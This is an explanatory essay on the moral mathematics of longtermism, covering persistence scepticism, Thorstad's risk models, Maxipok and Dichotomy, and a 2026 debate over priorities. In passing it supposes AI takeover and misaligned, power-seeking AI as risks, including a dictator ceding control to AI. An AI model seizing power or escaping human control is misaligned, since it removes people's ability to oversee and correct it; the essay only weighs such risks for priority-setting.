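In their paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi define persistence scepticism as the view that the effects of everything except the end of human-originating civilisation will eventually fade. On this view, dictatorships and changes in values make no lasting difference in expectation, however important they seem at the time.

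A persistence sceptic should not prioritise preventing AI takeover either. The sceptic would aim to keep some human-originating civilisation in existence, and a civilisation built by AI systems after a takeover, which they would probably build, would count as one. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this removes the case for AI alignment, the highest priority in Ord's *The Precipice*.

MacAskill thinks human-led futures differ greatly from one another, as well as from AI-led ones, and the range of possible dictators supports him. Anyone who replies that human-led futures differ little from one another but a great deal from AI-led ones has given up persistence scepticism, because they accept that an event this century could permanently change how good civilisation is. A sceptic who accepts this for AI systems' goals needs a reason to reject it for a dictator's goals.

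If a consistent sceptic also couldn't say whether our successors would be better or worse than us, they would worry most about disasters that left no species able to start civilisation again. Most people who work on existential risk have a much longer list of dangers in mind.

### Preventing extinction, or postponing it

Preventing extinction once gains little if the danger keeps returning, as the two-state calculation showed. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence is worth *v*, and every century has the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

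*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, which raises the chance of surviving it by *f* × *r*. Surviving brings the value of this century and of the expected future after it, *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, which simplifies to *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore

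*f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *r* = *f* × *v*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%, because a higher risk makes the reduction more likely to save civilisation but also shortens the future that civilisation can then expect.

Preventing extinction is worth far more if the danger is temporary. In Thorstad's model of a time of perils, the risk is 20% per century for a while and then falls permanently. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one:

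| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, staying alive until Monday is worth almost any effort. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

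Thorstad doubts that the period of high risk will be short and that the risk afterwards will be tiny. Greater international unity would make governments care about more people, but some countries already contain over 5% of humanity, so unity could multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most about 20. In Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when the main source is new technology. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it.

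In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) finds similar problems in well-known calculations. Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, if the Earth could support people for another billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in every century would have to be below about two in a million, and nobody alive today can control the risk in most of those centuries.

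A calculation about pandemics contains the same error. It was based on the assumption that spending $250 billion would lower the risk of extinction from disease by 1% in every future century, and one of its models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

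The forum essay *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* disputes Thorstad's conclusion and cites an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² people. The size of the future weakens his objection if there is any reasonable chance of reaching safety. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the perils end after this century, leaving a risk of one in a million per century. Cutting today's 20% risk by a tenth would then be worth about 200 centuries in expectation, 2,000 times what it is worth if the risk never changes. As with Tarsney's models, nearly all the value comes from an unlikely scenario. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the simple model to more complicated patterns of risk and persistence, which makes it easier to see how much each assumption matters.

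*High risk, low reward* sets aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the perils. That is a large omission, because AI-enforced treaties, a world government and settlements around other stars are among the most likely ways for risk to fall and stay low. But if one of these makes survival last, it could make other things last too. Ben Millwood makes this point about space in a comment on Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). If settlements are too far apart for a single disaster to reach them all, their ideas and institutions may be just as hard to destroy. Millwood allows that someone could still expect only survival to last, but they would have to explain why survival differs from everything else.

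### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom proposed that people who want to do as much good as possible from an impartial point of view should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule of thumb Maxipok. It covers more than extinction, since a permanent global tyranny could also be an existential catastrophe, but it does not distinguish between outcomes that count as OK.

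MacAskill and Assadi test the precise claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long run, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at preventing existential catastrophe. Under this claim, for example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible benefit might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible benefit from reducing existential risk.

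Maxipok would be good advice if Dichotomy were true. Dichotomy is the claim that likely futures are either near worthless or near some very high value, with little in between, and that nothing we do can change that pattern. Only which group the future fell into would then matter. Bostrom suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation would converge on the best course, but this idea has the difficulties described in the discussion of fixed moral values. MacAskill and Assadi consider two other defences of Dichotomy.

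#### A limit on value

If there is a limit to how good a future can be, and the limit is fairly low, most futures in which civilisation survives might come close to it. The limit has to be in the right place, however. Suppose value rises with the number of happy lives *W* according to

value = 1 − e^(−*W* ÷ *c*)

where *c* sets how quickly value approaches its limit of 1. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, and a million years on Earth would bring the total to about 10¹⁴. If every life counts as happy, the results are:

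| *c* | Value already achieved | After a million years on Earth | After settling the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10¹³ | 1% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |

The middle row fits Dichotomy. In the top row, most of the possible value has already been achieved, so the future matters much less. In the bottom row, a civilisation that stays on Earth falls well short of the limit but is not worthless. There is no independent reason to choose 10¹³.

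Theories of this kind also make the value of an action today depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, or live on planets we'll never see, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd. Badness may have no limit even if goodness has one, as their Infernotopia example suggests. Bad futures could then differ enormously in value, and making a terrible one less terrible could matter more than anything else.

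#### The best uses of resources

Dichotomy might also hold because the best way to use matter and energy is vastly better than almost any other. For someone who thinks only pleasure matters, the best use might be computers arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. If ordinary good uses had less than a thousandth of that value, a society that didn't aim for the best would achieve almost nothing by comparison.

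The evidence on how intense pleasure can get is mixed. Dostoevsky wrote that he would give ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may follow the same pattern.

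MacAskill and Assadi suggest testing our intuitions with a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble. The gamble gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. It would have the higher expected value if the best possible experience were more than a thousand times as good as your own best moments. Most people would probably still take the guaranteed years. That counts against differences in value that large, though it may only show that people can't imagine experiences so much better than their own.

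Evolution gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few seconds, but nothing can improve them as much in so short a time. Natural selection would therefore have favoured intense pain more strongly than intense joy. Minds that people designed might not have this imbalance. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the whole question.

#### Sharing resources

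Even if the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest, different groups may use their resources differently. Suppose people who pursue the best use control 30% of the stars and everyone else achieves a thousandth as much per star. The future would then have about 30% of the greatest possible value, well away from both groups of futures in Dichotomy. Raising the first group's share of the stars to 31% would add about one percentage point of that value. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add only 0.3 points, because it would save a future worth 30% of the maximum.

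A defender of Dichotomy could reply that one power will control everything. That would rule out a division between powers, but a single ruler could still spend some resources well and waste the rest.

Uncertainty about these questions also counts against Dichotomy. Averaging a prediction that futures fall into two groups with one that spreads them evenly leaves many futures in the middle. Dichotomy could still dominate the average if its best futures were far better than those of other theories. But by the same reasoning, a theory on which the best uses were 100,000 times better than the rest would dominate Dichotomy, and one on which they were ten billion times better would dominate that theory, with no obvious place to stop.

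Maxipok could still serve as a rough guide despite these arguments. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the forum version of the paper, thinks the heuristic may be valuable even if its strong form is false, and worries that confusing the two makes the heuristic harder to discuss. Someone without time to work out the effects of every action might do quite well by reducing existential risk, but following the rule is dangerous when it leads them to overlook a large downside.

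### Splitting an action's value in two

MacAskill and Assadi separate the two ways in which an action can improve the long run. Let *P*₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action and *P*₁ the probability with it. Let *K*₀ and *K*₁ be the expected value of the future in each case, if no catastrophe happens. Then

change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

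They call the part before the plus sign the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The rest is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the surviving future better or worse.

They apply the formula to an example called Strong World Government. Terrorists can build weapons that would kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that this happens during the century. A strong world government would reduce the chance to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. If the future without this government is worth 1, the formula gives

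(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Under Maxipok, forming the government is the right choice, even though it makes the future worse. A loss of 5% isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe, so the rule leaves it out. Maxipok also gives no reason to take an action that leaves the risk at 1% but makes the surviving future 2% better. Under the formula, that action would gain 0.0198, about twice as much as removing the risk completely.

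The example depends on the danger ending after one century. If the 1% risk would otherwise return every century, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be about 94%, which is already worse than a certain future with 95% of the value. So Maxipok gives the right answer when the danger is long-lasting and the government reliable, but the wrong one when the danger will soon pass. A temporary government would be better still if people could be sure of removing it.

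### Can anyone tell which actions help?

The formula's results are only as reliable as the estimates used in it. The unforeseeable effects of small choices plausibly cancel out, as explained at the start. Cluelessness is a more serious problem when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no obvious way to weigh them. For example, AI safety research could prevent an AI takeover, but it could also speed up AI development or make AI more useful to a dictator.

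Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering that science might matter more. We may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we can include "everything I haven't thought of" as a possibility, and that acting on the best available estimates remains reasonable. This defends the decision but offers little reassurance about the result, because the medieval missionaries could have made the same argument.

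Another response is to replace single probabilities with a range of estimates, and to call one action better than another only if it is better on all of them. For instance, if reasonable estimates of an action's trajectory impact ran from −0.05 to +0.05, we could not settle whether to take it even if its existential impact were certain to be +0.01. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range would make AI safety work so ineffective that malaria nets would be better. They admit that this is less clear than the same claim about a single best estimate.

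Greaves and Tarsney also suggest paying for research or saving money until somebody finds a better use for it. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, on condition that part of the money stay invested for 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Greaves and Tarsney find such patient giving promising, though governments could seize the money or later trustees could misuse it. Someone who expects AI to settle the most important questions within decades has little reason to save for centuries, and would find research that produces answers soon more useful.

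### Minimal and expansive longtermism

If only a few actions have a predictable effect on the far future, longtermism should change only a few important decisions. Greaves and Tarsney call this view minimal longtermism. On this view, philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources towards reducing the existential risks from new technology. Expansive longtermism holds that more kinds of action help, that the far future should govern more decisions, and that more of the world's income should go to improving it.

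The other candidates most directly affect how many actions are useful. If people can influence who rules, which values last and who owns the stars, there is much more to do than prevent technological disasters. Greaves and Tarsney are confident mainly about reducing technological risks, including through some indirect methods such as better forecasting and health systems that detect outbreaks early. They think the case for most other actions depends much more on subjective probabilities.

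Some decisions, such as how a transport minister spends the bus budget or what someone eats for breakfast, don't include options like funding AI safety or agreeing a nuclear treaty. Greaves and Tarsney consider an argument that these decisions still matter to the far future. A good breakfast makes somebody work slightly better, which slightly raises economic growth, and growth may affect the long run for better or worse. If the future contains 10³⁰ lives, even a minute effect could matter more than how the food tastes. They find this suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows whether the effect shrinks faster than the stakes grow. The argument also doesn't help anyone choose a breakfast unless someone can tell whether faster growth is good.

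They use a simple model to estimate how much the world should spend. Spending on existential risk and on everyday consumption both have diminishing returns, with each doubling of spending bringing the same benefit. The world now spends about 0.001% of its income on existential risk. If the next dollar spent on that does *R* times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year, their figures imply that the best ratio of risk spending to consumption is

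*R* ÷ 4,000

The world should spend about 0.25% of its income on existential risk if *R* is 10, and about 71% if *R* is 10,000. Greaves and Tarsney think reasonable people could hold either view.

At the higher figure, most people might work on preventing disasters, with almost nothing left for the arts, leisure or medicine. Greaves and Tarsney think such a society would be unstable, because people would burn out or rebel. The direct methods might also soon stop being cost-effective, leaving good government, education and peace as the best ways to reduce risk further. An ambitious longtermist society could then look much like one people would want for their own benefit.

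### The 2026 debate over priorities

In May 2026 Hutchinson wrote that longtermists had shifted their focus from extinction to other dangers, especially extreme concentration of power. This puzzled her because extinction still looked like the clearest case of a lasting effect.

She saw some good reasons for the change. AI systems understood human instructions better than many people had expected ten years earlier, which made takeover by a completely alien system seem less likely. AI was improving quickly enough to outpace governments, but slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it. The US government also respected the separation of powers less than she had expected at this stage. But she suspected that some of the shift came from the political mood and the wider appeal of opposing concentrated power.

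MacAskill replied the next day that AI safety mostly isn't about extinction in the relevant sense, because an AI-led civilisation would still spread to the stars. He gave less than a 1% chance to an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever doing so, and more than a 50% chance to an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. He said cluelessness lowers the chance of an event whose effect people can predict, but not by enough to change the comparison.

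These figures are for events that would do different amounts of harm. A 1% chance of losing everything reduces the future's expected value by 1%, so an event with a 50% chance would have to change that value by an average of 2% to matter as much. A 2% change is small if futures vary as widely as MacAskill believes. But people must also be able to influence the event and know which outcome to prefer, and his estimates don't show that they can. One commenter asked whether the figure below 1% allowed for mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules.

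MacAskill also reported a survey from the Existential Security Summit in February, which asked people to rank areas for a highly capable person who could work on any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effect on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth. Space governance came last of nine, despite the importance of who controls other star systems. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that those who chose to reply were probably unrepresentative. Even a larger survey of that summit would only measure the opinions of people already interested in existential security, and those opinions could be wrong.

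In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant suggested that preventing extinction would be easier because it would attract wider support, while improving the values of a surviving civilisation would be more neglected. MacAskill agreed and pointed out that the US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. For 340 million Americans, that would justify spending $3.4 trillion to lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, even without counting anyone born later.

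Preventing one danger can also reduce another. A commenter on Hutchinson's post noted that a dictator who relied on AI to stay in power might hand over more control to it, making AI takeover more likely. Hutchinson was unsure, but inclined to give dangers other than extinction somewhat more weight than before, though she worried that she was partly following the fashion.

MacAskill estimated that these communities still devoted ten to a hundred times as much money and labour to AI safety as to preventing extreme concentration of human power. One more talented person might therefore do more good by working to prevent such concentration, even if AI takeover is the greater danger.
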